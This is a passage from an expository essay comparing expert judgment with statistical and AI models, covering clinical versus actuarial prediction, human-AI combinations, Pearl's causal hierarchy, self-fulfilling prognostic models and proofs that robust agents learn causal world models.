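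Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Stock pickers get plenty of practice and see results every day, but the results mostly reflect chance. Those who happen to do well become confident in a skill they do not have. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is generally a poor guide, because it depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is.

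Parole boards are closer to the stock picker, though for a different reason. They have some useful cues, but outcomes arrive years later, and they never learn what the prisoners they kept inside would have done. *Expertise*, a chapter from an online text on corporate decision-making, points out that recruiters and admissions officers also seldom see how their choices turn out, and that most fields in which simple formulas beat experts lack either reliable cues or good feedback. An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau fits this. He found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges and admissions officers. Nurses and doctors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks and not at others.

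Quick feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

The two conditions show when an expert has real skill, but a skilled expert can still do worse than a formula. Chess meets both conditions as well as any activity does, and computers beat every grandmaster. Kahneman and Klein say algorithms clearly do better in two situations: when the cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently, and when outcomes are so predictable that people do worse only because their attention lapses. The research on fire commanders is also a weaker test than Meehl's comparisons. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by their reputation among other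 professionals, so the studies can show that experienced commanders do better than novices but not that they would beat a good formula.

For many fires, however, no good formula exists. Building one takes a trustworthy list of the facts that matter, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon, and the formula must be worth the cost. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, raises the possibility that experts' methods are about as accurate as a human brain can manage with limited time and information, even where a formula would do better. He leaves the question open because experts do as well as the formula in some areas.

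Recognition does not help much with a new kind of case, because it too depends on past cases. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. They have not learned from any earlier fire what happens next. A good expert can notice that the situation is strange and begin to reason about it deliberately, as some doctors do when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. A simple risk score still produces a number in such a case, unless its designers have added a check for unusual inputs.

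### Testing for knowledge that the model lacks

Experts often claim to know things that are not in the data a model is given. Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a way to test this claim in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). They point out that comparing the expert's accuracy with the model's is not enough, because an expert can be much less accurate than a model and still know something useful.

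The following table, simplified from their example, shows how many days longer or shorter than average four patients stay in hospital. Information in the record adds or subtracts four days, and something only the doctor notices adds or subtracts one.

| From the record | What the doctor notices | Actual stay | Model's forecast | Doctor's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +1 | +5 | +4 | +2 |
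| +4 | −1 | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| −4 | +1 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| −4 | −1 | −5 | −4 | −2 |

The model's forecast of a patient's hospital stay is always off by one day, and the doctor's is always off by three. But of two patients with the same record, the doctor gives the higher forecast to the one who stays longer. Using the doctor's ranking to add a day to the model's forecast for that patient and subtract a day for the other would make every forecast exact.

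The test looks for this pattern in real data. Let X be the recorded facts, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. If the expert knows nothing useful beyond X, then among people with the same X, the prediction should have no relation to the outcome:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

To check this, Alur and colleagues pair up people whose recorded facts are identical or nearly so. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. They then count the errors and repeat the process many times. If the swapped predictions are nearly always worse than the real ones, the expert was using something that is not in the recorded facts.

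Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask about them. Alur and colleagues treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or have to come back within 30 days of going home. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

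| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome whom it admits | Other patients whom it sends home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The highest cutoff gives the most correct decisions, but using it means sending home more than a quarter of the patients who needed the hospital. A cutoff of 2 is a fairer comparison with the doctors. It misses slightly more of these patients than the doctors did but avoids many unnecessary admissions.

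The doctors still knew something that the score left out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical entries for all nine facts, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the right one in 42 of those 44 pairs. Without extra knowledge, they would have been right in about 22.

Part of that success may have come from admission itself, which could help to make the doctors' prediction come true. Patients in hospital can get urgent treatment more easily than patients at home, and such treatment counted as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not allow for such effects. They think missing outcomes are a much smaller problem here than usual, because a different specialist normally decides on the treatment and because they could see which discharged patients came back. The result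 also applies only to these nine facts. If the doctors' advantage came mostly from asking about blood thinners, a longer form might remove it.

### Averaging a manager and a model

Extra knowledge helps only if there is a good way to combine it with the model's forecast. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business situations. In all five, the combination did better than either forecast alone. On average it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a gain of 16%, which implies a rise from about 56% to 65%. They also examined the simplest combination, an equal average of the two forecasts.

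Averaging can help even when the manager is clearly worse than the model, because one's errors partly cancel the other's. Set the model's average squared error at 1. Let v be the manager's, and let c be the average product of their errors, which is positive if they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The average of the two forecasts then has a squared error of

(1 + v + 2c) / 4

Suppose a model's mean squared error is 1, a manager's is 2, and the company averages their forecasts. If their errors are unrelated, the average has a mean squared error of (1 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, which is 25% less than the model's. If they usually make the same mistakes, so that the mean product of their errors is 1, the result is (1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.25, and the company would do better to use the model alone.

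The manager's knowledge therefore matters a great deal. In *Judgmental versus statistical prediction* (1993), Yaniv and Hogarth propose that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information is available and whether both have it. They also recommend combining the two. A manager who has heard that a competitor will open across the street next month can correct an error the model is bound to make. If the manager has only read the same sales figures as the model, they are more likely to repeat its mistakes and add some random errors of their own.

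*The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* reports a laboratory study that used 68 monthly series from the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods. Combined forecasts were more accurate than single ones, especially over short periods. But when people used their own unsystematic judgment to combine several judgmental forecasts, the results were far worse than a plain average.

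A fixed average that includes an expert's forecast is a statistical rule. Meehl's followers can easily accept it, as they accepted Wittman's scale of psychiatrists' impressions. It gives experts a lasting role as a source of information, but not the final decision.

Economic forecasting offers better evidence for letting experts adjust a model as they see fit. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares model forecasts that economists had adjusted with the same models' mechanical forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, though with significant exceptions. One would expect this if economists hear about strikes and tax changes before these show up in a model's data. Economists also learn within months how accurate their forecasts were.

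### When the person has the last word

Many institutions show an expert the model's answer and let the expert decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

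The results are reported as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
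| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with the system than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, the kind Meehl's argument covers. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination seemed to do better than either alone. That gain is estimated from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine, whereas in most decision tasks both produce a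 complete answer and the person has to choose between them.

Whether combining people with a system improved accuracy depended more on which was better alone than on the kind of task. One of the experiments used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate system for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the system was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

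Both tasks left room for improvement. If the person's and the system's errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time for the reviews and 95% for the birds. People captured most of the possible gain with the birds, but with the reviews they did worse than if they had always accepted the system's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the system. If so, having the final say is most useful to experts who already do well without the system.

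Showing people the system's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Dividing a task between the person and the machine in advance may work better, but only three of the experiments tested this, and their results are too uncertain to tell.

These findings agree with the older evidence, in the previous section, that experts who can change a rule's answer usually do worse than the rule. But the results varied enormously between experiments, many of the participants were students or online workers rather than trained experts, and the AI systems were all older than those in use now. The comparison is also with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and a hospital may not know in advance which that will be. Such a hospital might reasonably choose a combination that does better than its doctors and slightly worse than its software.

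It is difficult to keep a person in charge only to catch rare "broken leg" cases, where the model lacks a decisive fact. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise algorithms and watch for changes in conditions, but they cite evidence that operators become passive and less alert once an algorithm is doing the work. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite problem in a large pilot that randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool for choosing the best programme for each jobseeker, which the caseworkers largely ignored.

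### Aims that the score leaves out

All of these studies measure performance on an already defined task, but public agencies often have several aims and have never settled how to rank them. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that housing authorities' priority categories for vouchers reflected a loose mix of ideas about who deserves help, ties to the local community, and health. A model that predicts which applicants will still be homeless in a year could be very accurate yet serve only some of these aims. A caseworker who knows a family can take the others into account.

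One reply is that an agency can write its aims into the rule, by giving extra points for illness or for years spent in the town. This has the advantage of letting the public see the weights and argue about them. Discretion also lets irrelevant events influence decisions. Alur and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eren and Mocan, which found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

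But whoever writes the rule has to think of every relevant aim in advance. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing because of his risk score, was 70 and nearly blind. The legislature could have made an exception for old or disabled prisoners but did not, and under the 2024 law the parole board had no power to make one for him.

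## The case that recorded data cannot guide action without causal knowledge

Suppose Louisiana's legislators were rewriting the 2024 parole law and wanted to know whether earlier hearings, closer supervision, or more places in anger management classes would most reduce crime after release. They couldn't learn this from TIGER, which estimates who will reoffend under the arrangements that produced its data. A board member with 20 years of experience may not know either, since she has never seen the same prisoners under different arrangements. Critics who make this argument therefore apply it to experts as well as models. They hold that a record of what happened, however long it is and however well a formula fits it, does not settle what would happen if someone acted differently.

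### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the argument its most general form. In *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie, he sorts questions into three levels. Let X be whether a prisoner takes a course and Y whether he reoffends.

- Association, P(y | x): how often do prisoners who took the course reoffend?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how often would prisoners reoffend if the state put all of them through the course?
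- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): this man skipped the course (x′) and reoffended (y′). How likely is it that he would have stayed out of trouble if he had taken it?

We can answer the first question from ordinary records and the second from a trial that assigns places by lottery. Nobody can observe the answer to the third, because the man has only one life, yet courts ask such questions whenever they decide whether a doctor's mistake caused a death. Pearl claims that more data from one level is never enough to answer questions at the next. Answering them requires either data from the higher level or assumptions about what causes what. He regards most machine learning as elaborate curve-fitting at the first level.

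Here are invented figures for 200 prisoners, half of whom took a course:

| Conduct in prison | Reoffended, took the course | Reoffended, did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 20 of 80 (25%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Broke rules | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 32 of 100 (32%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

The people who took the course did better overall than those who didn't, but worse than those with the same conduct who didn't take it. Whether the state should expand the course or close it depends on which came first, the conduct or the course.

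In one causal model, the conduct came first. Wardens gave most of the places to prisoners who were already behaving well and who were less likely to reoffend anyway. Conduct is then a confounder, and the fair comparison is between people with the same conduct. Half of the 200 have a clean record, so the rates would be

everyone takes the course: 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 60% = 42.5%

nobody takes it: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%

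The course does harm, perhaps by introducing prisoners to new accomplices, and the state should close it.

In the other model, wardens filled the course's places by lottery, and the course then improved people's conduct. The course works partly by helping people keep a clean record, so comparing only people with the same record would hide much of its benefit. The right comparison is the bottom row, 32% against 44%, and the state should expand the course.

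Both models reproduce every number in the table. A formula fitted to the table would give each prisoner the same forecast, with the same accuracy, whichever model was true. The dates would show which model is correct, but they are not in the table, and a program that received only the table could not work them out. A person could look them up, which shows that causal knowledge can be easy to get.

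Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost every causal model, another model would produce exactly the same records but imply a different effect for some intervention. "Almost every" is meant in the mathematical sense. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare as drawing exactly one half when picking a random number between 0 and 1.

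The theorem also covers the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Suppose a lottery trial finds that half of the prisoners who take the course reoffend, as do half of those who don't. The course may affect nobody, or it may stop everyone who would otherwise have reoffended and cause everyone else to reoffend. If a man took the course and reoffended, the course made no difference to him in the first case but caused him to reoffend in the second. A larger trial of the same kind would not show which is true.

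Even without any assumptions, records limit the possible effects of an action. In the table, 32 of the 200 prisoners took the course and reoffended, and they would have done the same if everyone had taken it. Of the 100 who did not take it, anywhere from none to all might have reoffended if they had. So between 16% and 66% of the 200 would reoffend if everyone took the course, and by the same reasoning between 22% and 72% would if nobody did. These ranges are too wide to be useful here, but assumptions narrow them. Much of Pearl's own work consists of rules for calculating the effects of actions from ordinary records, once someone has supplied a diagram of what affects what.

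The advice then depends on the diagram, which people usually draw. Meehl's comparisons give some reason to worry, because in them trained people misjudged what their own observations meant. Saying which of two things came first is arguably easier than weighing 21 facts about a prisoner, but a mistake is more dangerous. Bad weights usually make a formula slightly less accurate, while a wrong arrow in this example turns good advice into bad.

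### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

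Some invented numbers illustrate what could have gone wrong. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't, while 10% of other patients die. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have asthma, and all 100 get intensive care.

- deaths among patients with asthma: 5% of 100 = 5
- deaths among the others: 10% of 900 = 90

A model trained on these records correctly forecasts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else. The hospital lets the model decide and sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. The patients with asthma go home, and 20 of them die instead of 5. The 5% forecast was P(death | asthma) under the old routine, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 20%.

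Adding each patient's treatment to the data would not solve this. Every patient with asthma got intensive care, so a model could not learn the 20% from the records.

No hospital used the rule, because doctors recognized the mistake. The researchers chose a simple regression with an AUC of 0.77 over the most accurate model, a neural network with an AUC of 0.86. The network had presumably learned the same thing about asthma, and nobody could see what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was about as accurate as the complex ones but let doctors inspect each input's effect on the prediction and remove that effect.

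That is a practical answer that doesn't require a return to unaided judgment, but it does need a reader who knows how the hospital treats each kind of patient. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, expect the same problem in most important settings, because if something is serious enough for someone to build an algorithm, people are probably already doing something about it. Their actions shape the data, as intensive care did here.

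### Harm that accuracy does not reveal

In the invented example, checking the model's accuracy would expose the mistake, because 20% of patients with a forecast risk of 5% would die, and the model's AUC would fall from 0.53 to 0.45, which is worse than chance. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which AUC stays the same or rises while patients die unnecessarily.

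Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these are the patients it was helping. With invented numbers for 200 patients, the result might be:

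| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die under the new policy. The model still looks better, because it always ranked patients with slow-growing tumours above the others and the policy widened the gap between the two groups.

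A useful model can also score badly once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model divides patients into two equal groups, one with a 30% risk of a heart attack and one with a 10% risk. Doctors give the first group a drug that lowers its risk to 10%. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50, no better than chance, because the drug worked. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would stop using it.

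Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and observed rates, gives a better warning. The cancer model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survived. But the usual remedy for poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would correctly forecast 20%, and the centre would have even more reason to withhold the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no useful difference, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment has no effect.

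These proofs assume one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, and real policies are more complex. The danger is still plausible, because doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

Counting survivors would reveal the drop in the table from 100 to 80. Van Amsterdam and colleagues agree that hospitals should track outcomes, but other things change at the same time, such as drugs, staff and the mix of patients, so a drop may not be due to the model. They would rather give the model to a randomly chosen set of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

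Doctors could make the same mistake without a model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that when doctors withdraw treatment they judge futile, the patient usually dies, which seems to prove them right. Some of those patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction changed how the patient died, and they also get in the way of learning. The most informative patients are those who were treated despite a bad forecast, and a strict cutoff leaves none of them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies an artificial lung to transplant patients because a model puts their chance of survival below 10%. The hospital would never find out if the machines improved enough over the years to save many such patients.

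### Do most decisions need more than a prediction?

Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. Because of these problems, they argue that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child welfare. They found evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight, though for some tools the evidence was only partial or circumstantial.

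The first of the seven flaws is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A dropout score can put both a student who is failing mathematics and a student whose family is moving to another city at the top of the list. Tutoring might keep the first student in school, but it won't keep the second. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a judge sets a high bail because the defendant seems risky and the bail makes another offence more likely. A focus on prediction can also narrow the options considered. A risk score can help decide whom to lock up, but it is little help in finding ways to get more defendants to turn up in court.

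The most direct objection is that many policy choices are what Kleinberg and colleagues called "prediction policy problems", such as whether to carry an umbrella or replace a hip. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no problem in their analysis where one could find the best intervention without a causal model.

A clinic with one drug and too few doses only has to decide who gets the drug, not which intervention is best. Suppose the drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter. A 40% risk then falls by ten percentage points, and a 4% risk falls by one. The patients at highest risk benefit most, so the clinic can choose whom to treat using only an accurate prediction of risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that cholesterol drugs work roughly like this. The clinic still relies on a causal claim about the drug, but trials have already tested it. So Kleinberg and colleagues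 are right about cases in which people know what the action does and the benefit rises with the risk. The benefit does not rise with the risk in the radiotherapy example or in the case of the student who is moving away.

Results from education are mixed, as one would expect if the conditions hold in some places but not others. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. Liu and colleagues also cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout, which found little or no effect.

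The burden of proof also falls only on developers. A judge who sets bail by instinct doesn't know what bail does to defendants either, but no one asks her to justify her method before she uses it. If developers can't meet the burden, the decision goes back to her. Wang and colleagues do suggest other replacements, including a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, though they don't propose this for bail. A lottery would also show what a loan or a college place does for people, which ordinary records can't show, whether a judge or a formula uses them.

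### Experts learn from uncontrolled experience too

If records can't reveal the effects of actions, how did doctors learn them? The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, an early champion of randomized trials, raised this question in 1952 against colleagues who thought every patient too unusual for statistics. In a passage that Recht quotes, Hill says that clinicians choose treatments based "upon what they have seen happen before", whether in two or three cases or in twenty. Those remembered cases are also records, but there are fewer of them. A doctor who has never seen a patient with asthma and pneumonia outside intensive care has the same gap in her experience as the model has in its data.

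The doctors in the pneumonia project used other knowledge to save the patients. They understood what asthma does to the lungs, and they knew their hospitals' routine. Much of the knowledge about asthma comes from physiology and trials, and any of the doctors could have learned it from a textbook.

A causal explanation can also be wrong. Doctors once gave drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. This causal reasoning sounded right, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1989, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Pearl's argument therefore supports trusting experiments over both the formula and the expert. It supports trusting the expert over the formula only where she has experimental or equally strong evidence that the formula's designers left out.

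### The Wright brothers and the birds

Sometimes no records exist because nobody has yet tried the action being considered. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that people handle such cases by forming theories that go beyond the data, or even against it, and then running experiments to produce the evidence they lack. They call the gap between a belief and the evidence available for it a "data-belief asymmetry". They think new knowledge depends on such gaps, which psychologists usually treat as bias.

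Their example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a machine carrying a person could not fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot of the time, died in a crash in 1896. In 1903, after a public failure by Samuel Langley, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew that December.

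The Wrights also studied birds, but they looked at how a bird holds its wings when it turns rather than how much it weighs. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel and measured how much lift many wing shapes produced at different angles. They found that Lilienthal's figures overstated lift. In Pearl's terms, LeConte relied on an association between weight and flight among animals, while the Wrights intervened by setting the shape of a wing and observing the result.

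Felin and Holweg conclude that prediction from past data suits routine decisions, but that rare and important ones need a theory of what to try. They argue that AI systems can't supply such a theory, because their output reflects what people have already written or done.

They admit that they picked the example with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. This is a serious weakness. A fair test would have to count everyone who held on to an idea against the evidence, including inventors of perpetual motion machines. An investor in 1900 who backed every such person might well have lost everything, and the theory gives her no way to choose among them.

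The Wrights didn't need to believe in flight against the evidence to justify their experiments. Suppose a sensible reader of LeConte and Kelvin had put the chance of success at 2%. If success were worth $1 million, the expected return would have been $20,000, so a series of experiments costing $1,000 would still have been an excellent bet. Careful use of the evidence would therefore have justified the same wind tunnel, though strong belief may explain why the brothers persisted when others didn't.

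The story also makes the evidence look more one-sided than it was. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the one that killed him, and the Wrights began from his records. They succeeded partly because they changed their minds when their own measurements disagreed with his.

The example best supports the need for experiments, but it doesn't show that only a person can run them. A program that chose the next wing shape and read the instruments would also be intervening. Whether such a program could choose well is a separate question from whether the language models of early 2024, which Felin and Holweg had in mind, could choose well from text alone.

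### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had already argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that text alone is not enough even to understand language. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it excels at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

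This works for small talk. When A invents a coconut catapult and sends B the instructions, the octopus can reply with the kind of praise B has given before. It doesn't know what a coconut is and couldn't build the catapult, but A finds meaning in the reply and is satisfied. Then a bear attacks, and A urgently asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't send a useful answer, because B never discussed anything similar.

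Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that the octopus in their thought experiment can't learn this relation because it has access only to the language. They make the same point with a program that is trained on a huge amount of code but never sees what the code does when it runs. The program might learn to write code that looks right, but it couldn't learn from its training what the code should output.

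One objection is that the octopus had read too little. Two castaways may never mention bears, but other people have written a great deal about them, including what happened to people who fought back and people who lay still. An octopus that had read all of this could send A sensible advice. Some of this text also reports interventions. A published drug trial, for example, describes what happened when researchers gave the drug to people chosen at random. Pearl's limit applies to records of what people happened to do, which are only part of what a library contains.

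Bender and Koller can reply that good advice about bears would still not show that the octopus knows what a bear is. That may be true, but A's survival depends only on whether the advice works. The octopus would have serious trouble with a danger that nobody had described, and so would a person who knew the island only from books. Unlike an octopus with only the cable, though, the person could go and look. The argument also applies only to systems trained on nothing but text, not to those that also learn from images, from people's corrections or from the results of running their own code.

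## The case that learned systems can acquire causal knowledge

Defenders of learned systems can accept Pearl's limit and reply that a system may learn from more than observations made under one set of conditions. It can also learn from data collected under several sets of conditions, from text in which people report their experiments, or from the results of its own actions.

In the example of the prison course, 80 of the 100 prisoners who took the course had a clean record, but the table could not show whether the course was the reason. Records from a second prison would have helped. Suppose that prison has similar inmates and puts all of them through the course. If 80% of them end up with a clean record, the course improves conduct. If only 50% do, the same share as among the first 200 prisoners, it makes no difference. A program with both sets of records could draw the right conclusion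 without anyone running a deliberate experiment, though it would have to assume that the inmates of the two prisons are alike.

### What betting well requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that is robust to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. An agent here is anything that chooses between options in pursuit of a goal, and it is robust if it keeps choosing well when conditions change. The proof depends only on the agent's choices, so it applies equally to a person and to a neural network, however either learned.

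A simplified version shows how choices can reveal causal knowledge. A lamp either comes on tonight (Y = 1) or stays off (Y = 0), and an agent wins $1 for betting correctly. If nobody interferes, the lamp comes on with probability p, which we don't know. Before betting, the agent learns that someone will cut the lamp's power with probability q. The probability that the lamp comes on is then

(1 − q) × p

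The agent should bet on the lamp coming on as long as this is above one half. We raise q from 0 in small steps and watch for the point at which the agent changes its bet. If it always bets well, it changes where the two bets are equally good:

(1 − q) × p = 0.5, so p = 0.5 / (1 − q)

An agent that switches at q = 0.286 is therefore betting as if p = 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.70. If the true p were 0.6, it should have switched at q = 0.167, and it would have made the worse bet at every q between 0.167 and 0.286.

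So far we have only a probability. To find a causal link, we add a wall switch, X, which may or may not have a connection to the lamp. We repeat the procedure while someone holds the switch off (X = 0), and again while someone holds it on (X = 1). Suppose the agent changes its bet at 0.286 in the first case and at 0.444 in the second:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.70

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 / 0.556 = 0.90

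The agent bets as if turning on the switch makes the lamp 20 percentage points more likely to be on. If both changes had come at the same q, it would be betting as if the switch had no effect on the lamp. With a payoff that also depends on the switch, we could test in the same way whether the lamp affects the switch.

The example in the paper works like this, except that the payoff can be any known function of the bet and the two hidden variables. Its q is also the probability that nobody interferes, so the change comes at 0.714 instead of 0.286. The paper's formula agrees. Betting on the lamp has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if nobody interferes and of −1 if the power is off, and 1 / (1 − 0.4/(−1)) = 0.714. (The inequality printed below the formula is the wrong way round, but this does not affect the result.)

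Real agents make mistakes, so suppose ours may fall short of the best possible average winnings by up to 5 cents a bet. It could then change its bet at any q from 0.25 to 0.32, and we would infer a p between 0.67 and 0.74. Allowing a shortfall of 10 cents roughly doubles that range. Richens and Everitt proved that, in general, the error in the inferred causal model grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small, and that the model may omit the weakest causal links. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well after any such change.

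### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The theorem applies to an agent that does well under a very large set of changes, including every mixture of changes that force relevant variables to any value. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. An agent without this information would face a harder task and need to know at least as much. To exclude trivial cases, the theorem assumes that no single choice is best in every environment. The result can also fail in rare environments where the numbers happen to cancel out.

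A more serious restriction is that the agent's choice must not affect the things it is betting on. This is true of a bet on the lamp but not of a parole board's decision, which changes what the prisoner can do next. The theorem therefore does not cover many of the decisions where causal knowledge matters most. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to these decisions, because they made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

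Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received some treatment. She can't try out random decisions there, so to sort these patients well from the first day, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system that did as well would need the same knowledge.

None of this shows that such a system exists. The theorem establishes only that if an agent is robust, it has a causal model. Richens and Everitt add that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, so none can be robust. A system trained only on the first prison's records, however large, could not reliably forecast conduct in the second.

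The theorem therefore supports Pearl's side as much as the other. It implies that pattern-finding at any scale cannot cope with every change without causal knowledge. But it also undermines the idea that a system must start from a causal diagram drawn by a person, because any system that became robust in some other way would have acquired causal knowledge anyway.

### Agents that act

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose actions change their surroundings. Such an agent acts, sees the result and acts again, and it can pursue many different goals that each take several steps. They proved that anyone who can observe its choices can work out approximately how likely each action is to have each result.

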